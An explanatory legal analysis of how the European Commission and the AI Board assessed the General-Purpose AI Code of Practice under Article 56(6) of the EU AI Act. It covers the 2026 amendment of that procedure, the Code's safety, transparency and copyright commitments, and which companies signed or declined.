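# The EU's adequacy assessment of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

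## The legal basis: who judges a code of practice, and by what procedure

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models and offer them in the European Union. It gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Code gained this role only after publication, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board (the AI Board) confirmed on 1 August 2025 that it was, in the Commission's words, "an adequate voluntary tool" for the purpose. The AI Board consists of one representative of each member state.

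Such a finding is usually called an adequacy assessment, and Article 56(6) of the Act governs it. The EU's legislators rewrote that paragraph in July 2026, changing who judges a code and what the judgment can lead to.

### What the Act requires, and why it provides for a code

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and companies can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A provider is the company or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

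Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation of the model for the authorities, give usable information to companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

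Article 55 adds duties for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, the most capable GPAI models. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its provider must evaluate it, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses at Union level. The provider must also track and report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

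These duties are broad, and Article 55 itself does not specify how many evaluations are enough or which risks a provider has to look for. In EU product law, a harmonised standard normally fills this kind of gap. European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, companies that follow it have a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that they comply. But standards can take years to write, as the think tank interface pointed out in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and the GPAI duties applied from 2 August 2025. The Act therefore provides for a code in the meantime.

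Under Recital 117, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles, providers should be able to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. Only a suitable harmonised standard gives them the presumption of conformity. A provider that uses neither has to demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means", which in practice means making its own case to the Commission. SpringLex's *Article 56 Codes of practice* (2024) reproduces the recital together with the original article.

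### Who wrote the Code, and when

Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, is responsible for getting codes written. It may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, industry, academics and independent experts may support the work. For this Code, the AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they had a first draft ready by 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024).

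The final version of the Code appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* credits the Code to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) puts the number of stakeholders above 1,400. The Code has a Transparency chapter and a Copyright chapter for all GPAI providers, and a Safety and Security chapter for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

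Article 56(9) required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, a deadline the Code missed by more than two months, as Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission* noted. The Act attaches no consequence to missing that date, but it does attach one to missing 2 August 2025, and the Code was ready a little over three weeks before then.

### Article 56(6) as it stood on 1 August 2025

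The original paragraph contained two separate procedures, which are easy to run together because both end in something that a layman would call approval.

The AI Office and the Board had to assess whether a code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publish this adequacy assessment. Afterwards, they had to monitor regularly whether the code and its participants achieved the code's objectives. The member states took part through the Board.

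Approval by implementing act, a binding Commission measure, was optional. Under the original wording, the Commission "may" approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union". The measure would have gone through the examination procedure, in which a committee of member states' experts votes on the Commission's draft. A qualified majority against the draft stops it, subject to an appeal. The Act does not define "general validity". The same phrase appears in Article 40(9) of the General Data Protection Regulation, on codes of conduct for handling personal data, but that does not settle what it would have meant for an AI model provider that had declined to sign.

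The Commission and the Board assessed the Code, but the Commission never adopted an implementing act to approve it, so the Code has never had general validity. The Commission gave its assessment in an opinion, C(2025) 5361, and the Board issued its own. Both are dated 1 August 2025, the day before the GPAI duties began to apply. The Board seems to have acted without a plenary meeting, since the Commission lists none between 30 June and 24 October 2025.

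The original text of Article 56(6) had no rule for disagreement between the AI Office and the Board. It required them to publish "their assessment", in the singular, as if they would always reach one view. If the Board had found the Code inadequate and the AI Office had found it adequate, it would have been unclear from the article whether providers could rely on the Code. The question did not arise in 2025 because the two bodies wrote separate documents that reached the same conclusion.

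### What would have happened without an adequate code

Article 56(9) allowed the Commission to adopt implementing acts with common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office deemed the code inadequate after assessing it. These rules would have gone through the same committee vote and, unlike the Code, would have bound every provider.

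This helps to explain why the positive finding came on 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply. If the code had still been unfinished on 2 August, or had been found inadequate, Article 56(9) would have allowed the Commission to adopt binding rules, but not required it to. The positive finding meant that neither condition was met.

The fallback is also relevant to the gap about disagreement between the AI Office and the Board. The legislators made the trigger for common rules depend only on the AI Office's opinion of a code, so even under the original text the two assessors were not quite equal.

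### The objection that the wrong body made the assessment

Article 56(6) names the AI Office as an assessor, but the document of 1 August 2025 is an opinion of the Commission. One could object that the Commission took over a task that the legislators had given to someone else. The article's wording lends this some support, because lawyers usually assume that different names refer to different actors. Paragraph 6 uses "AI Office" for the assessment and "Commission" for approval by implementing act. Paragraph 9 makes the same distinction, with the AI Office finding a code inadequate and the Commission then adopting common rules.

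Article 3(47) of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu displays alongside Article 56, defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and adds that references to it "shall be construed as references to the Commission". In law, then, the AI Office is not a separate body that could hold a power against the Commission. The drafters wrote "AI Office" to indicate which staff would do the work. The Commission has used both names. Before the adequacy finding, the European Commission told providers in its *General FAQ* (2025) that they could rely on the Code once the AI Office and the AI Board had assessed it as adequate.

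That reply seems sufficient on the legal point, but it leaves a separate worry about independence. The AI Office appointed the people who led the drafting, organised the process, and then, as the Commission, judged the result. The definition makes this overlap plainer, because the AI Office is part of the Commission. The Board was the only assessor from outside the Commission, and the AI Office provides its secretariat. The weight given to the Board's view therefore matters, and the legislators changed it in 2026.

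### The amendment of July 2026

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, made the change by replacing the whole of Article 56(6). The regulation mostly deals with other matters, above all later dates for the rules on high-risk AI systems. The Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports. The tasks moved as follows, clause by clause.

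| Task under Article 56(6) | Until 26 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor whether participants achieve a code's objectives, and what the codes contribute to applying the Act | AI Office and Board | Commission and Board |
| Assess whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office and Board | Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board" |
| Monitor whether the codes achieve their objectives | AI Office and Board | Commission, with the same regard to the Board's opinion |
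| Publish the adequacy assessment | AI Office and Board | Commission |
| Approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity | Commission, if it chose to | No one |

Given the definition in Article 3(47), replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" does not change the substance, but it removes the objection about competence for any future assessment.

The Board used to assess codes jointly with the Commission, but now it only advises the Commission. The original text did not say what would happen if the two disagreed. Under the new text, the Commission decides. It must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, which is strong language, and it would be in breach if it ignored the opinion or never asked for one. But it could consider a negative opinion carefully and still find a code adequate.

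The Board still monitors the participants jointly with the Commission under the paragraph's opening sentence. The next sentence also covers monitoring, which was harmless repetition when both sentences named the same two bodies. Now the second sentence makes the Board an adviser, even though the two tasks overlap heavily.

The legislators gave their reasons in recital 41. The Commission should hold powers to lay down harmonised conditions by implementing act only where they are strictly necessary, and the same recital justifies removing two other such powers elsewhere in the Act. Codes of practice, it continues, have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity", so approving them by implementing act is not strictly necessary. Providers should be able to rely on a code that has passed the assessment in Article 56(6). (In the signed text the recital bases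 this on Articles 53(4) and 54(2). The second reference looks like a slip for Article 55(2), because Article 54 concerns the representatives that providers from outside the EU must appoint.)

This argument for dropping an unused power is reasonable but slightly circular, because the legislators removed general validity on the ground that codes have little legal effect, when it was the one route in Article 56 by which a code might have gained more. More usefully, the recital confirms that the assessment alone is enough for providers to rely on a code. Without that confirmation, a strict reader could have taken "approved code of practice" in Article 53(4) to mean a code approved by implementing act.

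Recital 41 does not explain the Board's reduced role. Its reasoning concerns only implementing acts, and the Parliament and the Council could have deleted the approval power without changing the joint assessment. The other recitals give no reason either.

They also left Article 56(9) unchanged. The Commission can therefore no longer give an adequate code a higher status, but it may still be able to replace an inadequate one with binding rules. On the most natural reading, the paragraph's cut-off of 2 August 2025 applies only to an unfinished code. The other condition, a finding of inadequacy, has no date. If the Commission's monitoring later led it to reverse its view of the Code, it could argue that it still had the power to adopt common rules.

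### Whether the amendment touches the 2025 finding

The Digital Omnibus contains transitional rules for some matters. For example, providers of systems that generate synthetic content and were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to mark that content in a machine-readable way. The Omnibus has no transitional rule for codes of practice that had already been assessed. The legislators neither confirmed nor withdrew the finding of 1 August 2025.

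The 2025 finding probably still stands. The Commission and the Board completed it under the procedure then in force, and a new procedure does not ordinarily undo acts completed under the old one. The finding would also come close to satisfying the new text, since it includes a published assessment by the Commission, and the Board reached the same result. Recital 41 supports this reading because it refers to codes "assessed as adequate pursuant to Article 56(6)" without distinguishing between versions of the paragraph.

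The Commission has taken a similar approach to a second code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published in June 2026. It covers a different set of duties under Article 50, which requires providers to mark AI-generated material and professional users of such systems to disclose deepfakes and certain texts. Under Article 50(7), that code was also subject to the procedure in Article 56(6). On 9 July 2026 the Commission and the Board confirmed that it was adequate, again in two separate documents. The Parliament and the Council had signed the amendment the day before, but the original procedure still applied because the amendment did not enter into force until 27 July.

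In *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), its guidance for prospective signatories, the European Commission explained that the law then required both assessments. Without them, adherence to the code would not have had the same value as proof of compliance. The Commission added that a single assessment under the amended procedure "will produce the same legal effects". No court has tested the Commission's reading, but it fits the text.

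Both codes therefore passed under the old rules. The new rules would most likely be used for a revision of the GPAI Code. Article 56(8) provides for reviewing and adapting codes, in particular as standards emerge, and the European Commission has committed to reviewing this one at least every two years, which means by July 2027 if counted from publication. If the review leads to a new text, the Commission alone would have to assess it, with the Board advising.

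## What the Commission and the AI Board examined and found

In the two documents of 1 August 2025, the Commission and the Board assessed the Code's text against the AI Act. They did not examine any company's conduct, and could hardly have done so before the duties began to apply. When the AI Office supervises a signatory, it judges separately whether that company does what it promised. One of the Code's objectives, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is to guide providers in demonstrating compliance, with the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it.

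### The criteria in Article 56

The only outright test in Article 56(6) is whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The other criteria come from earlier paragraphs of the article, and most describe what the AI Office and the Board "shall aim to ensure". This softer wording matters because the Code does not meet the criteria, read literally, in at least two places.

- **Coverage (paragraphs 2 and 6).** Paragraph 2 lists four issues that a code should deal with: how providers keep their model documentation up to date, how detailed the public summary of training content should be, what types of systemic risk exist at Union level, and how providers should assess and manage those risks.
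- **Objectives and measures (paragraph 4).** A code should state specific objectives and contain commitments or measures to achieve them, including key performance indicators "as appropriate". It should also take account of the interests of everyone concerned, including affected persons.
- **Reporting (paragraph 5).** Participants should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and with what results. The reporting should reflect differences in their size and capacity.
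- **Contribution to the proper application of the Act (paragraphs 1 and 6).** This is the purpose of having codes at all, and it is too general to exclude much.

The Commission found in its opinion, C(2025) 5361, that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission also found that the Code sets clear objectives and offers practical tools, such as a standard documentation form and appendices on types of risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* adds that the Commission considered the last criterion met.

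### Twelve commitments and the duties behind them

Commitment numbering restarts in each chapter, so three commitments are numbered 1. The table matches each commitment to the legal duty on the same subject.

| Commitment | What signatories undertake | Duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency 1 | Document each model and supply the information to authorities and to companies building on the model | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) |
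| Copyright 1 | Adopt and carry out a copyright policy | Article 53(1)(c) |
| Safety 1 | Adopt a written framework for managing systemic risk | Article 55(1)(b) |
| Safety 2 | Identify the systemic risks of the model | Article 55(1)(b) |
| Safety 3 | Analyse each risk, including by testing the model | Article 55(1)(a) and (b) |
| Safety 4 | Decide whether the risks are acceptable before proceeding | Article 55(1)(b) |
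| Safety 5 | Put safety mitigations in place | Article 55(1)(b) |
| Safety 6 | Protect the model against theft and attack | Article 55(1)(d) |
| Safety 7 | Report to the AI Office on the model's risks and mitigations | Article 55(1)(a) and (b) |
| Safety 8 | Assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company | Article 55(1)(b) |
| Safety 9 | Track, document and report serious incidents | Article 55(1)(c) |
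| Safety 10 | Keep additional technical records and, where necessary, publish summaries | Articles 53(1)(a) and 55(1) |

The transparency duties were the easiest to check. Annexes XI and XII of the Act list what a provider must document for the authorities and for companies that integrate the model into their own systems. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out three measures to meet these duties: draw up the documentation and keep it current, provide the relevant parts to those entitled to them, and protect the information's quality, integrity and security. The Model Documentation Form turns the annexes into fields to fill in and indicates who may see each item. Annex XI also has a second section, only for models with systemic risk, which covers matters such as evaluation results and adversarial testing. Signatories meet that section through Safety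 Commitment 10, so the Commission could treat both sections as covered, although the Transparency chapter alone does not cover both.

Article 53(1)(c) is less specific, requiring a copyright policy that, in particular, provides for respecting reservations of rights. EU law generally allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts five measures in the Copyright chapter. The measure on reservations commits signatories to follow robots.txt files, which website owners use to tell automated crawlers what to leave alone, and other suitable machine-readable signals. The other four cover the policy itself, lawful access when crawling, safeguards against infringing output, and a contact point for rightsholders' complaints.

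The Safety and Security chapter departs furthest from the wording of the law. Seven of its ten commitments elaborate a single point of Article 55(1), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. The Act does not specify a method, so the drafters had to design one, and the assessors had to decide whether following it would satisfy the law. Under Safety Commitment 4, for example, signatories define their own tiers of risk and explain why they consider a given level acceptable. The Commission could find that this covers the duty because the provider must justify its choice and report it to the AI Office. But neither the Code nor the adequacy finding sets a common threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release.

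### One duty in full: reporting serious incidents

Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of a model with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them, including possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

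The Act does not specify how many days would be an undue delay, which information is relevant, or how a model provider should learn of an incident involving another company's product. Many incidents would occur in such products, since other companies build them on the provider's model.

Safety Commitment 9 has four measures on these matters, in the version of the chapter that the European Commission (2025) published on 10 July. Signatories look for incidents in sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for users and downstream companies to report them. They collect specified facts, including what harm occurred, the chain of events, how the model was involved and what they have done in response. They keep the records for at least five years. And they send a first report within a fixed number of days:

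- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model)
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

The signatory updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

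The period starts on the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, as ALLAI (2025), a Dutch civil-society organisation, explains. Suppose a hospital uses software built on a model, the software recommends a wrong dose, and a patient dies. If the model's provider reads about the death on 1 June but only concludes on 4 June that its model was probably involved, its first report is due by 14 June.

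The Commission matched these provisions to Article 55(1)(c). Every element of the legal duty has a counterpart in the Code, and most counterparts are more precise than the law. The deadlines also have a precedent in Article 73 of the Act, which gives providers of high-risk AI systems two days to report incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents. Because the legislators chose these periods for a similar duty, it would be hard to argue that they amount to undue delay here. The five-day category for cybersecurity breaches goes beyond the Act's definition of a serious incident.

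The Code seems more lenient than Article 73 in one respect. The outer deadline for reporting incidents with high-risk systems runs from awareness of the incident, but under the Code it runs from awareness of the model's involvement, which may come later. A signatory that investigates slowly could therefore report later and still meet the deadline, although the Act's "without undue delay" requirement still applies.

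The law firm Latham & Watkins has criticised the Code for leaving the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The criticism is partly fair, since the Code sets the reporting deadlines much more firmly than it defines the events that trigger them. When a chatbot gives discriminatory advice, for instance, a provider still has to decide whether this infringes an obligation protecting fundamental rights and whether its model caused the infringement. But the vagueness comes largely from the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49), which a voluntary code could not have narrowed. It makes the Code less useful to signatories but does not show that the Code fails to cover the reporting duty.

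### The missing performance indicators

The Code has no key performance indicators, although Article 56(4) mentions them. These would be measurable targets, such as the share of rightsholders' complaints that a provider answers within a month. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still contained examples, but the third draft, of 11 March 2025, removed them. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes this as part of a shift from prescriptive rules to expected results, which gave providers more freedom in how they met the Code's safety aims.

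The Commission's opinion acknowledged and accepted the gap because, according to CADE's summary, the reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, were adequate for the current stage of implementation. *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (Werner, 2025) reports that the Commission also encouraged exploring performance metrics and wider reporting in later versions of the Code.

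The words "as appropriate" legally allow the Commission to do this. Methods for testing the most capable models were also changing quickly in 2025, so plausibly nobody knew which numbers would be worth measuring. A bad indicator could have been worse than none if companies had concentrated on reaching the number.

The substitute works much better for the Safety and Security chapter than for the other two. Signatories of that chapter send the AI Office their frameworks, a report on each model and any incident reports, so the Office regularly receives material it can compare with the commitments. The Transparency and Copyright chapters have no comparable routine, and signatories keep documentation and hand it over on request. The Code therefore has neither indicators nor much regular reporting for providers without a systemic-risk model, and the Commission's reasoning is thin on this point.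 Paragraph 5 allows lighter reporting for smaller participants, which may justify some of the difference, but not all of these providers are small.

### Training data and copyright

The Code also omits the public summary of training content, which Article 53(1)(d) requires. The summary's level of detail is one of the four issues in Article 56(2), so on a literal reading the Code misses one of its subjects. The reason is that Article 53(1)(d) already requires providers to follow a template from the AI Office. The Commission published that template on 24 July 2025, eight days before the opinion, and all providers must use it whether or not they sign the Code. Further instructions in the Code would have been redundant at best. The finding that the Code covers Article 53 is therefore accurate only if one reads the Code and the template together.

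The Commission's most direct exchange with a critic was about copyright. The French Senate's *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), which its European affairs committee adopted on 14 May, addressed the Code while it was still in draft. The European Commission (2025) replied on 18 August, after the adequacy finding. It identified the senators' main concerns as how the Code and the template were being drafted and how much transparency they would provide. It said it had passed the committee's views to the experts before they finished the Code.

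The reply also explains what the adequacy finding means for copyright. The Act's duty to have a copyright policy is closely linked to copyright law but distinct from it. Signatories take preventive measures, which the Commission said generally involve some proportionality, and the AI Office supervises them. Rightsholders can still go to court over individual infringements. The Code can serve as evidence of compliance only with the AI Act, not with copyright law, so a provider that follows the Code's copyright chapter could still lose an infringement case.

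This addresses the fear that the Commission had approved a safe harbour for companies that train on protected works, but not a narrower complaint about coverage. According to LexBlog, the previous draft committed signatories to obtaining adequate information about training content they had not crawled from the web themselves, and the drafters removed this commitment from the final version. The measures on lawful access and reservations now cover crawling by signatories or on their behalf. But Article 53(1)(c) applies to a provider's whole compliance policy, and providers can also buy or download datasets that others have collected.

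The finding on Article 53 seems most vulnerable on third-party datasets. A signatory that relies on the copyright chapter alone has little guidance on what its policy should say about them. The Commission could reply that the general commitment to a copyright policy still applies to these datasets, and that the template makes providers disclose something about them, but disclosure is weaker than checking where the material came from.

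### The Board's assessment

The Commission noted in its opinion that the Board would issue a separate assessment, which suggests that the Commission reached its own view without formally waiting for the Board's. The Board's assessment mainly adds the agreement of the member states' representatives, which the original Article 56(6) required.

The Commission told the French Senate in a letter that all member states were closely involved while the experts wrote the Code, including through the Board's working group on GPAI models, and that all could give their views when the Board assessed the Code's adequacy. This involvement helps explain how the Board could finish its assessment 22 days after the Code was published. It also means that national officials who had commented on the drafts helped judge the final Code, so the Board was less detached than its position outside the Commission might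 suggest.

There is no public sign of dissent. The Commission's letter mentions neither a vote nor an objection, even though it was addressed to a parliamentary committee that had its own reservations, and the Commission's page about the Board lists only the joint outcome. This does not establish that the 27 states were unanimous. Article 65 of the Act leaves voting arrangements to the Board's rules of procedure, so a positive assessment alone does not show whether or how each state voted.

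### Criticism of the safety chapter

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that in March 2025, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft made assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary". If the final Code had kept that approach, it would have been hard to argue that the Code covered Article 55.

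The drafters changed the Code so that signatories must now consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society when they identify a model's systemic risks. In *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI welcomed the coverage of fundamental-rights risks and the provisions for external evaluation. It had contributed to the drafting and so had an interest in the outcome, but the text supports its assessment on this point.

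The Code still does not treat the categories equally. Signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A risk to fundamental rights goes through the full procedure only if the provider's own analysis identifies it as systemic. The Code therefore formally covers the duty, but its effect on fundamental rights depends heavily on how conscientiously each provider carries out that analysis.

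Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Members of the Parliament also criticised the final version for late removals of public-transparency provisions, weaker provisions on risk and the resulting legal uncertainty. The adequacy test gives little support to the criticism about publication. Article 55 requires providers to inform the authorities about serious incidents, and the only publication duty in Articles 53 and 55 is the summary of training content. Under the final Code, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. One can reasonably think this gives outside researchers too little information to check providers' work and still agree that the Code covers the legal duties.

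Another criticism concerns who falls under the chapter. According to interface, the drafters expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 providers at any time, whereas the Act's training-compute threshold captured about 33 models. One provider may have several models, so the discrepancy is probably smaller than it looks. The threshold is part of the Act, and the Commission can update it by delegated act. It does not affect whether the Code covers the duties of providers in scope.

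Legal scholars have raised the more basic question of whether a code was the right place for such choices. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* examines the Code's policy choices against the history of EU self-regulation, which critics often dismissed as an inadequate substitute for binding law until legislators began to back it with regulation. The AI Act provides that backing here, because its duties apply even to a company that ignores the Code. That is a good reason to accept a voluntary instrument, but the adequacy assessment does not settle whether these choices belonged in a code. A code could cover all of the law's duties and still contain choices, such as letting providers set their own level of acceptable risk, that a legislature might have made differently.

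## Who signed, who signed in part and who declined

An adequate code helps only the providers that sign it. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 organisations as signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, had signed one of the three chapters. Meta, the owner of Facebook and developer of the Llama models, had publicly refused to sign any of it. The large Chinese developers had not signed either, but they had not publicly refused as Meta had.

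### How a provider signs

A provider signs the code by emailing a completed Signatory Form to the AI Office. Someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, must sign the form. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), providers sign to signal their "intent to adhere". The procedure includes no check of the company's existing practices. The AI Office also said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out every measure, for instance on cybersecurity.

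Companies can sign by chapter, as MLex's *AI model providers told they can opt out* reported. According to the European Commission's answers to questions about signing, a company that leaves out a chapter loses the Code's help with the duties in that chapter and must show compliance by alternative adequate means. A provider without a systemic-risk model may still sign the Safety and Security chapter if it specifies which of its models it will apply the measures to. Companies that do not yet provide a GPAI model but may in future can also sign.

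There is no deadline for signing the Code. The Commission asked providers with a model already on the market to sign before 1 August because it wanted to know who intended to follow the Code before the duties began to apply. Kroet (2025), in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, wrote that these providers "needed to sign before 1 August", but the Commission did not require it. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, joined later, though it already had models on the market.

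Companies that met the request took a small risk by signing before the Commission and the Board had published their findings. Negative findings would have made adherence worth much less as proof of compliance. But signatories can withdraw at any time, and their signatures don't carry over if the AI Office updates the Code. The Office will invite them to sign the new version.

### The signatories at three dates

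The European Commission listed 26 full signatories at the start of August 2025. Its page listed 28 by April 2026 and 21 on 9 September 2026.

| Organisation | August 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | Yes | Yes | Yes |
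| Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Studio Delta | No | No | Yes |
| Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Virtuo Turing | Yes | Yes | No |
| re-inventa (in August 2025, "Re-AuditIA") | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Full signatories** | **26** | **28** | **21** |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | Safety and Security only | Safety and Security only |

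"Re-AuditIA" was on the first list, and "re-inventa" took its place on the second. These are probably the same organisation, but the Commission has not confirmed it.

Eight small organisations disappeared from the European Commission's online list of signatories between April and 1 August 2026, when the list had 21 names. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models took effect the next day. The Commission has not published a reason for the change, and as far as is known, neither has any of the eight.

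The organisations no longer listed may have withdrawn, as the rules allow. They may also have remained signatories but asked the Commission to stop naming them, since it undertook to list only those that agreed to be named. Or the Commission may have removed organisations that were not GPAI providers before enforcement began. TechInformed, citing Commission insiders, reported that the threshold for a general-purpose model was 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute, which few small organisations reach. Companies that only adapt someone else's model rarely count as providers either, because the adaptation itself would have to use a great deal of compute.

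The tidying-up explanation fits the timing and the kind of organisation that disappeared, but it is only a guess, and little-known names such as Open Hippo stayed on the list. The Commission updates the page continuously, so the list may have changed again since September.

### Signing with reservations

Several of the largest signatories criticised the rules as they signed. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final Code was closer than earlier versions to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that the Act and the Code still risked slowing AI development and deployment in Europe. It was specifically worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

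Nanna-Louize Linde, Microsoft's vice-president for European government affairs, said the company was signing to build trust in its models, but that the Act was complex and "would benefit from simplification". Mistral, the French developer, had been among the European companies that asked the EU to delay the Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed. OpenAI sounded more positive and called the Code a workable way to meet the EU's rules.

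Signing the Code therefore does not imply agreeing with it. Google signed despite a concern about copyright similar to the one that led xAI to reject the Copyright chapter. It seems to have decided that it could press its objections more effectively as a signatory. In its statement, Google promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code "proportionate", which in practice means arguing about how the Office applies it.

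### xAI, the partial signatory

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025, the day before the Commission published the first list. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes the company as saying that it supports AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions are an over-reach. It did not specify which provisions it meant.

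xAI's selection is unusual because it accepted the longest and most demanding chapter, which only a few companies need, and declined the two that concern every provider. Its reasoning is coherent if one thinks regulators should deal only with severe risks. But the selection changes less than one would think from xAI's statement, because the Act requires xAI to have a copyright policy and technical documentation whether or not it signs. Its complaint about innovation is therefore partly a complaint about the Act.

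xAI has since become part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and its position on the Code does not appear to have changed. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX named the AI Act among the regulatory risks facing its xAI subsidiary when it filed to sell shares to the public. In its safety framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) used terminology from the Safety and Security chapter and credited it in a footnote, so its staff were still working with the chapter they had signed. In September the Commission still listed the company under its old name and for that chapter alone.

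### Meta's refusal

On 18 July 2025, one day after the AI Office invited signatures, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign. Jackson (2025) reports in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* that Kaplan mainly objected that the Code creates legal uncertainties for model developers and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also cited a petition from 40 large businesses asking for a pause, and shared their concern that over-reach would hold back European companies building on frontier models.

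The standard reply to Kaplan's argument about scope is that a voluntary code cannot extend the law. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the Code's description of itself as guidance on existing obligations "without creating new ones". This is legally correct but does not fully answer Kaplan, because signatories undertake to follow the Code as written, and its requirements do exceed the Act's in places, such as the five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. Kaplan's phrase "far beyond" is harder to defend, since most of the commitments explain how to perform a duty that the Act already imposes.

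A better argument for Meta is that the Code also affects companies that refuse to sign it. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reported the Commission's view that the Code would be the benchmark for showing compliance. The Commission also suggested that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's. If officials judge every provider against the same text, its extra details matter to Meta too, but Meta also gains less by not signing.

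Meta's argument about legal uncertainty is weaker. The Commission has already accepted the Code's method for assessing systemic risk. Because Meta didn't sign, it has to persuade the Commission to accept its own reading of the same broad duties. Vague terms that come from the Act, such as "serious incident", apply to Meta whether or not it signs.

Meta could also have signed in part. The Transparency chapter stays close to the Act's lists of required documentation, so most of it does not seem to exceed the law. Meta refused all three chapters, which made its decision look like opposition to the EU's approach as a whole. Kaplan's remark that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" also suggests this.

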